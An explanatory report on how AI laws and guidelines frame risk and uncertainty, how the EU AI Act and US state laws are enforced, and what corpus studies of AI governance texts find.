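# How AI governance documents frame uncertainty and what that framing does to enforcement

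## How AI rules are written and enforced

AI governance documents are the laws, codes, guidelines and standards that governments and other bodies use to steer how companies build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Many of them concern harm that has not happened yet, and their drafters often know little about how likely it is. Drafters can use risk framing, which means treating the probability and severity of the harm as things that can be estimated. They can also use uncertainty framing, which means writing that nobody knows the probabilities, or even the full range of outcomes, and basing a duty or a power on that lack of knowledge.

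Suppose a company is about to release a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to answer questions and write computer code. Its testers have spent three weeks trying to make the model help a beginner grow a dangerous virus. They failed, but they tried only a few hundred approaches, and users will try millions. In country A, the regulator may restrict a model if it estimates that the probability and severity of harm together exceed a set level. The testers' report contains no probability, so the release goes ahead unless the regulator can produce its own estimate. In country B, the regulator may restrict a model for as long as it cannot rule out serious harm. The testers' report doesn't rule it out, so the regulator can restrict the model until the company provides better evidence.

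Both regulators read the same report, but their laws differ in three ways. The first is the burden of proof, meaning who has to prove what, and so who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. The second is the evidence threshold, or how much evidence of possible harm a regulator needs before it may use a power. The third is how easily anyone can change the rule a year later, when testers have better methods and know more. Real laws usually fall between these two extremes. The effect of cautious wording also depends on where it appears, because many documents, and many parts of documents, are not binding.

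### Which documents bind

Statutes are legally binding, and the main one in this report is the EU's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), which entered into force on 1 August 2024. As an EU regulation, it applies directly in every member state without national legislation. Legislators can also let the European Commission, the EU's executive, adopt two kinds of binding act. Delegated acts supplement or amend parts of a law without a full legislative procedure, and implementing acts set the practical details. Since 10 August 2026, an implementing act has governed how the Commission tests AI models and runs cases that may end in a fine (summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, 2026).

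The European Commission uses guidelines to explain how it interprets the law. They are not legally binding, and a court may interpret the law differently. Member states must still take the guidelines into account when they set penalties under the AI Act.

Codes and standards are voluntary, but following one can help a company show that it meets its legal obligations. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request. A product that meets one has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities take it to comply with the law until someone shows otherwise. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026, describes the Act's codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and specifies that they give no such presumption. Companies that develop general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, may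 still rely on a code to show compliance once the Commission has assessed it as adequate.

Frameworks are the loosest category. The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework are soft law, which means they offer organisations a method but no authority can fine anyone for ignoring them. "Framework" can also mean the safety plan that an AI company writes for itself. Such a plan can have legal force. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own published framework can face a civil penalty.

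### Recitals and operative articles

An EU law opens with a preamble of numbered recitals that give its reasons, followed by articles that create duties and powers. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a preamble has no binding legal force and cannot justify departing from the articles. But judges do use recitals to interpret ambiguous articles. The findings at the start of many American statutes play a similar role.

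In the July 2026 amendment, recital 40 gives the reasons for moving the start date of some duties, including late technical standards and national authorities that governments had yet to set up. Article 1(40) changes the date. The recital alone would have left the old date in force.

The new ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent shows how articles and recitals work together. Under the article, a company may not sell a system that foreseeably and reproducibly generates such images unless the system has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Only recital 12 describes what counts as adequate, namely measures in line with the state of the art that demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. It lists possible measures, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. A regulator could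 not bring a case for breach of recital 12, but a company disputing the meaning of "adequate" would find it hard to avoid the recital. Similarly, a sentence about scientific uncertainty gives a regulator a power only if it is in an article, since a recital can only influence how an article is interpreted.

### From a request for information to a court

Enforcement usually escalates in steps. A regulator asks for information, evaluates the product, orders a correction, restricts or recalls the product if the correction fails, and imposes a fine. The company can then go to court.

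For general-purpose AI models, the European Commission is responsible for the whole sequence, acting through its AI Office. The Act's definitions, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), treat references to the AI Office as references to the Commission. Four articles, each published on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, set out the steps: *Article 91* on information, *Article 92* on evaluation, *Article 93* on corrective measures and *Article 101* on fines.

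1. The Commission requests documents from the provider, the Act's word for whoever develops a model or system and places it on the market. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a misleading answer.
2. If the documents are insufficient to judge compliance, the AI Office may evaluate the model itself. It may also do so to investigate systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. It must first consult the European AI Board, on which the member states sit. The Commission can demand access through an API (a channel by which software queries the model) or to the source code, and can appoint independent experts.
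3. The Commission may then request measures. These run from compliance with the provider's ordinary duties, through steps to reduce a systemic risk, to restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. To request risk-reducing steps, it needs an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern".
4. It may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules or ignores a request, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

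Article 93 lets the European Commission "request" measures, but a provider that refuses can be fined. Before most of these steps, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the company. If the company offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. In its published answers on enforcement, the Commission describes technical dialogue as its "first tool of choice", with its formal powers in reserve.

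National market surveillance authorities, which also police product safety, are responsible for most oversight of AI systems, as distinct from the models inside them. The European Commission's *Article 79* entry sets out their procedure. An authority with "sufficient reason" to think that a system presents a risk evaluates whether it complies with the Act. If it does not, the authority gives the operator (usually the provider or the organisation using the system) at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the operator fails to act, the authority can provisionally ban the system from its national market. Other member states and the Commission then have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a practice that the Act prohibits. If none of them objects, the ban counts as justified. The order to the operator requires a finding of non-compliance, so a separate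 provision, Article 82, covers systems that comply but are still dangerous.

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has also directly supervised AI systems built on a general-purpose model that the provider or another company in its group developed, with exceptions for areas such as regulated products and law enforcement, and AI systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. The Office has powers over these systems close to those of a competition authority. If it has reasonable grounds for suspicion, it can open an investigation, enter business premises, copy records and seal rooms. It must send the company preliminary findings before deciding that the company has broken the rules, and it can add periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day the company fails to comply. Where national law requires a judge's permission for an inspection, the judge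 may check that the search is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but only the Court of Justice can review whether the investigation is necessary. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy regulator, supervises AI that EU institutions use.

American state laws give officials fewer enforcement steps. California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most capable models to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers, and gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report such an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). In both states the attorney general enforces the law by suing, and a judge sets the penalty, which in New York can reach $1 million for a first violation.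 The Commission, by contrast, fines a company first, and the company then appeals. SB 53 does not let any state body order a model off the market. Illinois relies partly on private auditors. Its SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

These laws apply in stages. The *Article 113* page from the British law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the AI Act's original timetable, but the July 2026 amendment postponed most duties for high-risk systems. These are systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit and policing, or in the safety parts of regulated products.

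| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | AI Act: general provisions and the first prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act: duties of providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 1 January 2026 | California: SB 53 |
| 2 August 2026 | AI Act: most transparency duties; the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models, including fines |
| 2 December 2026 | AI Act: bans on AI systems for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marking for generative systems already on sale before August 2026 |
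| 1 January 2027 | New York: RAISE Act. Illinois: SB 315, with audits from 2028 |
| 2 August 2027 | AI Act: duties for general-purpose AI models already on sale before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act: high-risk systems in listed sensitive uses |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act: high-risk systems in regulated products |

### How risk regulation became the model for AI law

Legal scholars did not at first expect AI law to take the form of risk regulation. *The Developing Law of AI* (Kaminski, 2023) recounts that their early debates were about who would be liable when software replaced a driver, doctor or judge. Regulators instead borrowed risk regulation, which had long been used for food, medicines, the environment and finance. Kaminski describes it as regulation that measures and reduces risks, and accepts those that remain in exchange for a social benefit. An expert agency usually runs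 it. Risk regulation addresses future harm and effects on whole populations, whereas a ban tries to prevent the harm altogether and liability law compensates individual victims afterwards.

Drafters of AI rules borrowed the impact assessment, a study that a developer must complete before going ahead, from environmental law because pollution was the closest analogy. Harm from AI, like harm from a factory, can spread thinly over many people, none of whom has enough at stake to sue. Its causes are hard to trace, its effects are hard to measure, and some of the injury is still only a chance of injury. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) traces the popularity of "risk-based" regulation to 1990s Britain, where policymakers wanted to relieve industry of rules they considered excessive and send scarce inspectors where they mattered most. The AI Act's tiers, from prohibited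 practices down to uses that the law leaves alone, follow the same logic.

AI rules borrow terms from older forms of risk regulation. A hazard is a source of possible harm, regardless of how likely the harm is. A model's ability to find flaws in banking software is a hazard, while the risk also depends on who can use the model and what prevents misuse. Risk assessment is the scientific estimate of how likely and how severe the harm is, and risk management is the decision on what to do about it. Older fields often assign assessment and management to different bodies. The AI Act uses "risk management" more broadly. As Fry describes the duty for high-risk systems, the provider, which is the company that wants to sell the system, makes the first estimate of the risks and their likelihood and repeats the exercise over the product's life.

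Kaminski's main complaint is that risk regulation carries "policy baggage". Choosing it assumes that society will use the technology and need only adjust it, whereas a regulator with the power to refuse the technology would still have to decide whether to allow it. In April 2023, before the EU had adopted the AI Act, Kaminski called the emerging AI rules light-touch. That description still fits the Singaporean and American frameworks, but it fits the Act less well now that the Commission can demand source code, recall a model and fine a company 3% of its turnover. The Act's outright bans also come from the more precautionary tradition that Kaminski wanted regulators to draw on. Outside those bans, though, the Act starts from the assumption Kaminski described, that the product may go on sale under conditions set by law.

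## Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Laws that allow a product onto the market under conditions usually tie those conditions to the size of the risk, which works only if somebody can estimate it. Economists and policy scholars have long tried to separate the cases where people can estimate risk from those where they can't.

The economist Frank Knight made the original distinction between risk and uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. With risk, people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation or from past records. With uncertainty they don't, usually because the situation is too unusual to belong to such a group.

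Knight distinguished three kinds of probability. A gambler can calculate that a fair die shows a six one time in six. An insurer gauges the chance that a building burns down by counting fires among thousands of similar buildings. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory has to rely on an estimate, because the odds can't be calculated and no other decision is similar enough to compare. Knight treated judging how far to trust that estimate as a separate exercise. Real cases lie on a scale between the insurer's position and the manufacturer's.

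Knight was mainly interested in probabilities and mentioned only in passing events so unexpected that nobody had considered them. The policy scholar Andy Stirling gave those events their own category. In *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience* (2012), he sorted knowledge into four states, based on whether people know what could happen and whether they know how likely it is.

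| State | What could happen | How likely it is | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Clear | Known | Road deaths in a country that records them |
| Uncertainty | Clear | Unknown | A new AI model helps someone build a biological weapon |
| Ambiguity | In dispute | Known | A hiring tool rejects people with career gaps at a known rate, and people disagree about whether that is harm |
| Ignorance | Unclear | Unknown | Damage to the ozone layer from industrial chemicals, before anyone suspected it |

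Unlike uncertainty, ambiguity can remain after the event. Stirling observes that people in the controversy over genetically modified crops often disagreed about what harm meant. Some meant harm to human health, and others meant harm to farmers' livelihoods or corporate control of seeds. Better statistics would not have settled that disagreement. Stirling also warns that the four states describe how people regard their knowledge, so two experts can place the same hazard in different rows of the table. A company and a regulator may well do the same, since a company that calls something a risk can offer a calculation in its defence.

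Ignorance is the hardest state for a regulator, who cannot attach a probability to a harm that nobody has identified. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) argues that this is the central problem with the most capable AI models and proposes a way to reduce it. One team writes detailed stories of possible catastrophes, insurance underwriters separately estimate the likelihood and cost of each one, and the two groups then repeat the process. American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. A federal programme asked them to estimate their losses from an imagined car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over central Atlanta. Each new story moves a harm from ignorance to uncertainty, but the underwriters' figure is still an estimate in Knight's sense because they have no record of similar attacks from which to calculate a frequency.

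### Uncertain facts and uncertain rules

All four states concern what people know about the world. Legal uncertainty is doubt about what a rule requires, and either kind of uncertainty can exist without the other. An employer may know exactly how often its hiring software makes mistakes and still not know whether a court would call the resulting harm "significant". By contrast, the AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations has high-impact capabilities. A developer can check its own records to see whether a model passes that threshold, but the number of calculations is a weak indicator of how likely the model is to hurt anyone.

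The remedies also differ. Testing and research reduce uncertainty about facts, while court rulings and official guidelines reduce uncertainty about rules. A vague law is therefore not an example of uncertainty framing, and legislators can frame uncertainty in very precise language.

### A hiring tool and a new model

Suppose a company uses software to screen CVs, and an audit finds that it wrongly rejects 2% of applicants. If 50,000 people apply each year, it will wrongly reject about 1,000 of them. If the errors are independent, the total will fall between about 940 and 1,060 in 19 years out of 20. This is risk in Knight's sense, because the applications form a large group of similar cases. A regulator can compare the tool with a rival that wrongly rejects 3%, and can see within a year whether a fix has worked.

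Suppose a developer wants to release a new AI model that might cause an accident killing 10,000 people. Experts put the probability anywhere between one in a million and one in a hundred. Multiplying the deaths by the probability gives between 0.01 and 100 expected deaths, a 10,000-fold range.

Anyone filling in a form with space for a single "risk level" has to choose one number from that range. The ordinary midpoint between the two probabilities is about one in 200, which gives 50 expected deaths. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale, where each step is a factor of ten, is one in 10,000, which gives one expected death. Both midpoints are reasonable, but if the law banned any model with more than ten expected deaths, the company could sell this one only if the form used the second.

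The single number also leaves out what kind of event it describes. A release would kill either nobody or 10,000 people, never 50. A factory machine that kills one worker a year could get the same score as the model, although an inspector could watch the machine and repair it. The number doesn't show how little evidence supports it, or that another month of testing might change it a hundredfold. Waiting for experience would not help much, because a regulator would need to see about 300 comparable releases without an accident to rule out a probability of one in a hundred with 95% confidence.

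Energy policy shows how much uncertainty a single figure can hide. In a 2010 article in *Nature*, Stirling compared 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of different energy technologies. Many of the studies gave narrow error ranges or none, yet their results differed by many orders of magnitude, and together they could support almost any ranking of the technologies. A minister who read only one study would have seen little sign of this disagreement.

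General-purpose AI tends to resemble the new model more than the hiring tool, and Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024) explain why in *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*. They divide risk into three components, as earthquake planners do: the hazard, exposure (who or what it could reach) and vulnerability (how badly those people or things would suffer). An employer can say a good deal about all three for its hiring tool, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't, because users keep finding tasks it wasn't trained for. The list of hazards is therefore incomplete, almost anyone could be exposed, and nobody can judge the vulnerability of people they haven't identified. Even a foreseeable harm may have no probability. Somebody will predictably trick a coding model into writing malicious software, but it isn't clear how to put a number on that before millions of people use the model.

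Zanotti and colleagues would keep risk assessment. They accept that analysts can express some doubts as ranges of probability, but they ask for a separate analysis of the "severe" uncertainty that remains. Fry similarly notes that debates about regulating risk often turn out to be about uncertainty. Their argument is conceptual and seems stronger for some harms than for others. Once a model has millions of users, its developer can count frequent failures, such as wrong medical answers, but has no such record for rare disasters.

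### How the AI Act defines risk

Article 3(2) of the EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. The hiring tool seems to fit this definition easily, but its risk depends on which event the probability refers to. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) shows that a system can look safe when measured per interaction and dangerous when measured over a year. The tool has a 2% chance of wrongly rejecting a given applicant, but a practically 100% chance of wrongly rejecting someone this year. The choice of event has little effect on the tool's legal category here, because legislators put hiring on a list of high-risk uses.

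For the new model, the definition gives no guidance on what to do with a range of probabilities, or with an accident that has never happened. Someone who treats probability strictly as an observed frequency would put the chance of such an accident at zero, while a Bayesian, who updates a prior belief as evidence arrives, would put it above zero. Given a range, a cautious analyst would use the top, and one who wanted to avoid unnecessary regulation might use the bottom. Gasiola and colleagues worry about "risk hacking", in which a company picks whichever method suits it. If only recorded harm counts, a company also has a reason to collect less data. The STEPS Centre's *Politics in the language of uncertainty* similarly warns that interested parties have strong incentives to choose the assumptions that produce the number they prefer.

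The word "combination" leaves another gap, since the Act does not require regulators to multiply probability by severity. If the lowest probability were right, multiplying would give 0.01 expected deaths for the new model, and a regulator might class it as a minimal risk despite the 10,000 possible deaths. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implicitly puts severity first, so that a regulator considers probability only for harms that are bad enough. As evidence they cite the ban on police use of live facial recognition in public places, which has exceptions but no test of how probable the harm is. Under this approach the new model would come under scrutiny whichever expert was right, whereas a regulator who started with probability could remove it from the list before considering how many people might die.

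Their reading fits the bans and the listed uses well, where legislators did the sorting themselves. It is less secure where a company has to judge its own risks, because Article 3(2) doesn't prescribe the order.

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk separately. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which Article 3(64) describes as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on matters such as public health and safety. It must also be able to spread at scale through the companies and products that build on a model.

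The hiring tool falls outside this definition however many applicants it rejects, because its mistakes do not come from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The new model probably falls inside it, because experts have foreseen the accident and Article 3(65) sets no minimum probability. The developer could still argue that nobody "reasonably" foresees a one-in-a-million event. An accident that nobody has imagined could count only through the model's reach.

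Neither definition mentions unknown probabilities, and systemic risk is defined as "a risk", so Article 3(2) applies to it too. Both definitions therefore use risk framing. The July 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), changed what counts as a safety component and added two definitions of company size, but it did not change these definitions.

### Systemic risk as a stand-in for uncertainty

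The legal scholar Samuel Carey argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* (2025) that "systemic risk" is a misleading label for uncertainty about what general-purpose models will do. In finance, the term refers to failures that spread between connected institutions, as was well documented in the 2008 crisis. EU legislators added it to the AI Act late in the negotiations, after ChatGPT had become popular, to cover harms that are still largely speculative. They had no measure of those harms, so they used a model's capabilities instead, and they defined high capabilities by comparison with the best existing models. A developer can therefore learn how its model ranks, but very little about what damage it might do.

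Carey draws three consequences from this.

1. **Uncertainty becomes a permanent part of the law.** Courts and regulators have to rely on science that may change. Carey compares this to EU rules on the mesh of fishing nets, which were meant to let small fish escape. Scientists later argued that catching the large ones weakened the breeding stock. The legal line can move too, because the European Commission may revise the thresholds as technology changes, and it can do so only by looking back at models that already exist.
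2. **Companies help decide what counts as a systemic risk.** The Act leaves much of the detail to a code of practice that model providers help to draft, and the providers run the evaluations. Carey expects them to favour harms that engineers can measure. The third draft of the code, for example, moved risks to fundamental rights onto a list of optional considerations.
3. **The split between models and systems leaves a blind spot.** The provider of a powerful model has duties concerning systemic risk. A company that builds a chatbot on that model may have only transparency duties, even though people would encounter the harm through the chatbot.

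Carey's first point conflates uncertainty about harm with uncertainty about legal obligations. The computing threshold is a poor guide to harm, but a developer can tell fairly easily from it whether it must notify the Commission. A sensible regulator would also revise the threshold as evidence improves, though this would make the rules somewhat less predictable.

The other two points are partly out of date. The final code replaced the third draft in July 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to test models itself and fine their providers. Providers still make the first assessment and hold most of the evidence, so their influence is still a concern. The AI Office's new powers over AI systems cover a developer's own chatbot but generally not a product that an unrelated firm builds on the same model. Carey concedes that heavier duties for such firms could crush small businesses.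 Carey predicted all three consequences from the text and legal theory, having no enforcement cases to examine.

The central claim, that the law acts on uncertainty without stating that it does, holds up better, at least for the systemic-risk duties. A developer must meet these duties because its model is powerful, whether the probability of disaster is one in a million or one in a hundred. Carey cites an estimate that about 25 models had passed the computing threshold by 2025, far too few to work out how often such models cause disasters. Leaving the uncertainty unstated matters when the Commission wants to request steps to reduce a systemic risk, because not knowing the probability isn't enough to justify the request. The Commission first needs an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern".

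### Can a regulator always pick a number?

Some scholars think the distinction between risk and uncertainty makes no practical difference. In an article summarised in the *Introduction to the Special Issue on Climate Ethics*, Dominic Roser argues that policymakers almost always have probabilities, even if these are only degrees of belief, and that they should use a poor estimate if it is the best one available.

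The new model shows why this is a serious objection. Suppose its benefits, perhaps through better medicines, are worth ten lives. That is one-thousandth of the 10,000 lives at stake in the accident, so a regulator who allows the release acts as if the accident's probability is below one in a thousand, and one who refuses acts as if it is higher. Either way the decision implies a view of the probability, and it seems more honest to state it. The statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions behaves as if they had assigned a probability to every possibility. Knight had already conceded part of the point, writing that whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no difference to how people act in an isolated decision. Somebody who knows only that an urn contains red and black balls has to bet as though the chances were equal.

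In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg used another urn to challenge this view. It holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Given a choice between a prize for drawing red and the same prize for drawing black, most people choose red. When the choice is between red or yellow and black or yellow, most choose black or yellow. The first choice implies that red is more likely than black, but the second implies the opposite, because yellow wins in both bets. No single set of probabilities fits both choices. People prefer the bets whose odds they know, which are 30 in 90 for red and 60 in 90 for black or yellow.

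Ellsberg tried these questions informally on colleagues, and later laboratory experiments found the same pattern. The result describes how people choose, so a follower of Savage can reply that most people are making a mistake. But some of the decision theorists Ellsberg asked knew the conditions and stood by their choices after thinking them over. It seems reasonable to care about both the size of a probability and the quality of the evidence behind it, and one number cannot convey both. According to *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026), risk scientists handle this by reporting subjective probabilities as a range, such as 25% to 50% rather than 40%, with a statement of how strong the underlying knowledge is.

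Public officials have a further reason not to rely on a bare number. Unlike an investor, a regulator that takes a product off the market has to give reasons that a court can check. Probability theory requires only that each person's beliefs be consistent with one another. One official can consistently believe that the accident has a probability of one in a million while another consistently believes one in a hundred, so a judge cannot use consistency to decide between them. But the judge can ask whether the evidence supports the range, whether the regulator ignored an important study, and whether a ban was proportionate. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability, which would give a court something to compare.

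This reply has limits too, because courts review expert judgment all the time, and a regulator could record how a panel of specialists arrived at its figure. But a court can't properly review a number without reasons. Stirling similarly accepts subjective probabilities as long as nobody presents one as the definitive answer. Roser's objection doesn't lead to weaker regulation either, since Roser thinks policymakers should follow precautionary intuitions even when they have probabilities.

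People can also accept that the harms of AI are uncertain and still oppose strict rules. Howell (2024) argues in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* that risk management cannot prevent harms that nobody can foresee, and that some harm is inevitable while society learns. Howell prefers rules for specific uses, together with insurance and redress after harm occurs. That approach would suit the hiring tool, whose owner could compensate the applicants it wrongly rejected, but it suits the new model badly. Compensation could not undo 10,000 deaths, and an insurer would need the probability that the regulator lacks in order to set a premium.

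## What corpus studies find in the texts

Carey, like Gasiola and colleagues, closely read a few provisions of the AI Act. Close reading can establish what one definition means, but not how often lawmakers use risk or uncertainty framing across hundreds of texts. That requires a corpus study, in which researchers collect a defined set of texts (the corpus) and analyse them all in the same way, so that others can repeat the work and check the result.

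Several teams have done corpus studies of AI governance documents, but most counted topics or words. Phutane's *Communication of Uncertainty in AI Regulations* (2023) comes closest to studying how officials write about what they do not know, but it covers only 12 documents.

### How a corpus study works

The results of a corpus study depend heavily on which documents it includes. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13 documents from international bodies such as the EU, the OECD and UNESCO. Eight came from the EU, and only one of the 13, the AI Act, was a regulation, so the themes it found mostly describe European guidelines and policy papers. A complete list of policy documents is also hard to compile. In *Framing governance for a contested emerging technology*, Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues (2021) note that no central database exists,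 and they found their documents by following policy debates and tracing references.

The next step is to find the relevant passages. A dictionary search extracts every sentence in the corpus that contains at least one word from a fixed list. This takes little effort and anyone can repeat it, but the search cannot distinguish between different senses of a word.

The next step is to code the passages, which means assigning each one to a category. Golpayegani and colleagues had a legal researcher code six documents by hand and ran a topic model, which groups sentences with similar vocabulary, on all 13. Two team members then agreed on a name for each group. Other teams use a large language model for the coding, because people can't read a thousand statutes in a reasonable time.

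Finally, the researchers check reliability by having two coders classify the same passages independently. A simple percentage of agreement can mislead when the thing they are looking for is rare, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two lawyers read the same 100 sentences and each marks ten as uncertainty framing, with only four in common. They agree on 88 sentences, but they would agree on about 82 if each had marked ten at random. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore only (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33.

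Whether a language model can replace one of the lawyers seems to depend on the task, so a team that wants a model to classify laws has to test it on laws. In *Jawboning the Fed* (2026), people and models sorted articles as favouring looser monetary policy, favouring tighter policy, or irrelevant. Individual people agreed with individual models on 62.5% to 75% of articles, about as often as they agreed with each other (67% to 68.3%). The models agreed with one another more often (81.7% to 83.5%), which may only mean that they make similar mistakes. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) reports a much worse result for models. Two people rating the relevance of 280 papers reached a kappa of 0.31, but kappa between a person and a model ranged from −0.008, no better than chance, to 0.172.

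### Twelve American documents

Phutane searched the US federal regulations website for "artificial intelligence" in April 2022 and found 250 notices, 55 proposed rules and 44 final rules. Notices often only ask the public for information, while final rules are binding. Phutane kept only the documents about regulating some application of AI, which left ten notices, one proposed rule and one final rule from eight agencies.

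Phutane searched the documents for the uncertainty words in the Loughran-McDonald dictionary, which two finance scholars compiled for company reports. Phutane read each matching sentence in context and kept 42 excerpts, then read the documents in full and found no more. Phutane sorted each excerpt into one of four types.

| Type | What is uncertain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | Chance variation, including noise in the data that trains a system | A standards agency refers to "varying and unpredictable circumstances" |
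| Model | How well a system that people designed will predict or perform | The usual safety tests may not work on a car without a steering wheel |
| Deep | Things that nobody has the knowledge or tools to measure | It is unclear how anyone could test whether a car that no human can control complies with the rules |
| Moral | How AI affects individual and social values | Should a company that trains an AI own the patent on what the AI invents? |

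Deep uncertainty in this scheme takes in both uncertainty and ignorance as Stirling defines them, and moral uncertainty is close to Stirling's ambiguity.

Agencies mostly described uncertainty in words and used numbers only for model uncertainty, when comparing crashes of automated and human-driven cars. Two thirds of the deep-uncertainty excerpts only stated the problem. Agencies were more likely to ask for the public's views on probabilistic uncertainty (70% of excerpts) and moral uncertainty (57%).

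These percentages describe very small groups. There are only 42 excerpts, and probabilistic uncertainty is the second most common type, so 70% must be seven of ten excerpts and 57% must be four of seven. The two thirds must be two of three, four of six or six of nine. Even with nine excerpts, moving one to another category would change the figure from 67% to 56% or 78%. Phutane was also the only coder, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have agreed, and Phutane lists this among the study's limitations.

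The mix of documents also weakens Phutane's inference that agencies disclose uncertainty early, before they write rules. Phutane notes that 23 of the 42 excerpts came from notices, but ten of the 12 documents were notices, so they averaged only 2.3 excerpts each. The one proposed rule, on driverless cars, supplied 17. The mix may also explain the finding about numbers, since agencies have crash statistics to quote on road safety.

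Phutane plausibly suggests that agencies may keep uncertainty out of binding text to avoid legal or political challenges, or because guidance is easier to change. A Canadian study that Phutane cites similarly found that disclosure was uncommon and appeared only in guidelines. The American sample can't be used to test any of this, though, because it contains only one final rule, which supplied two excerpts.

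The four types also mix uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about law. In one passage, a bank regulator says it may be hard to verify that an opaque AI system complies with fair-lending law. Phutane codes this uncertainty as moral, though it is at least partly about what the law requires. The excerpts that Phutane prints express uncertainty by describing a difficulty or posing a question. None bases a duty or a power on the lack of knowledge, so none uses uncertainty framing.

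### A thousand documents sorted by topic

The largest collection of AI governance texts is probably AGORA, an archive kept by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It holds laws, proposals, executive orders, standards and other documents that deal directly with AI. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery et al., October 2025) describes a pilot in which researchers from CSET and the MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to classify more than 950 of these documents. The number had passed 1,000 by the April 2026 update, which has the same title (CSET, 2026).

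The researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents and chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify the whole collection. For each of 24 risks, such as fraud or loss of privacy, the model scored a document 1 if the document did not mention the risk, 2 if it mentioned the risk briefly, and 3 if it set out specific measures against the risk.

Six documents give 144 such scores per reviewer, a reasonable number for comparing models. But all six came from American jurisdictions, and scores within one document are likely to share errors. A model could do well on these documents and still misread a type of text the test left out.

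The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns in the notes to its *AI Governance Map* that the model used to score documents tends to credit a document with covering a risk when the text merely contains governance-related language. This may have inflated one of the main results, that "governance failure" is among the most covered risks. Under the scoring rules, a document covers that risk only if it explains how governance might fail, so setting up a committee is not enough. The notes also caution that the collection consists mostly of American federal documents in English and is not representative of the world.

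*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses the same scores to separate breadth, the share of documents that mention a risk, from depth, the share of those documents that also describe specific measures. It covers 684 enacted and proposed federal documents whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with specific measures | Depth |
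|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 | 73 | 22% |
| Governance failure | 267 | 107 | 40% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 71 | 27% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 | 33% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 | 43% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 | 26% |
| Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| Interactions between several AI agents | 9 | 1 | 11% |

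No risk reached a depth of 50%. Security flaws appear in almost half of the documents, but only 11% of all 684 contain specific measures against them. The figures for interacting agents are consistent with the idea that lawmakers neglect the harms they understand least, but the figures for weapons and mass harm are not. Documents that mention weapons and mass harm are among the most likely to include specific measures, even though nobody can estimate the probability of an AI-assisted attack with much confidence.

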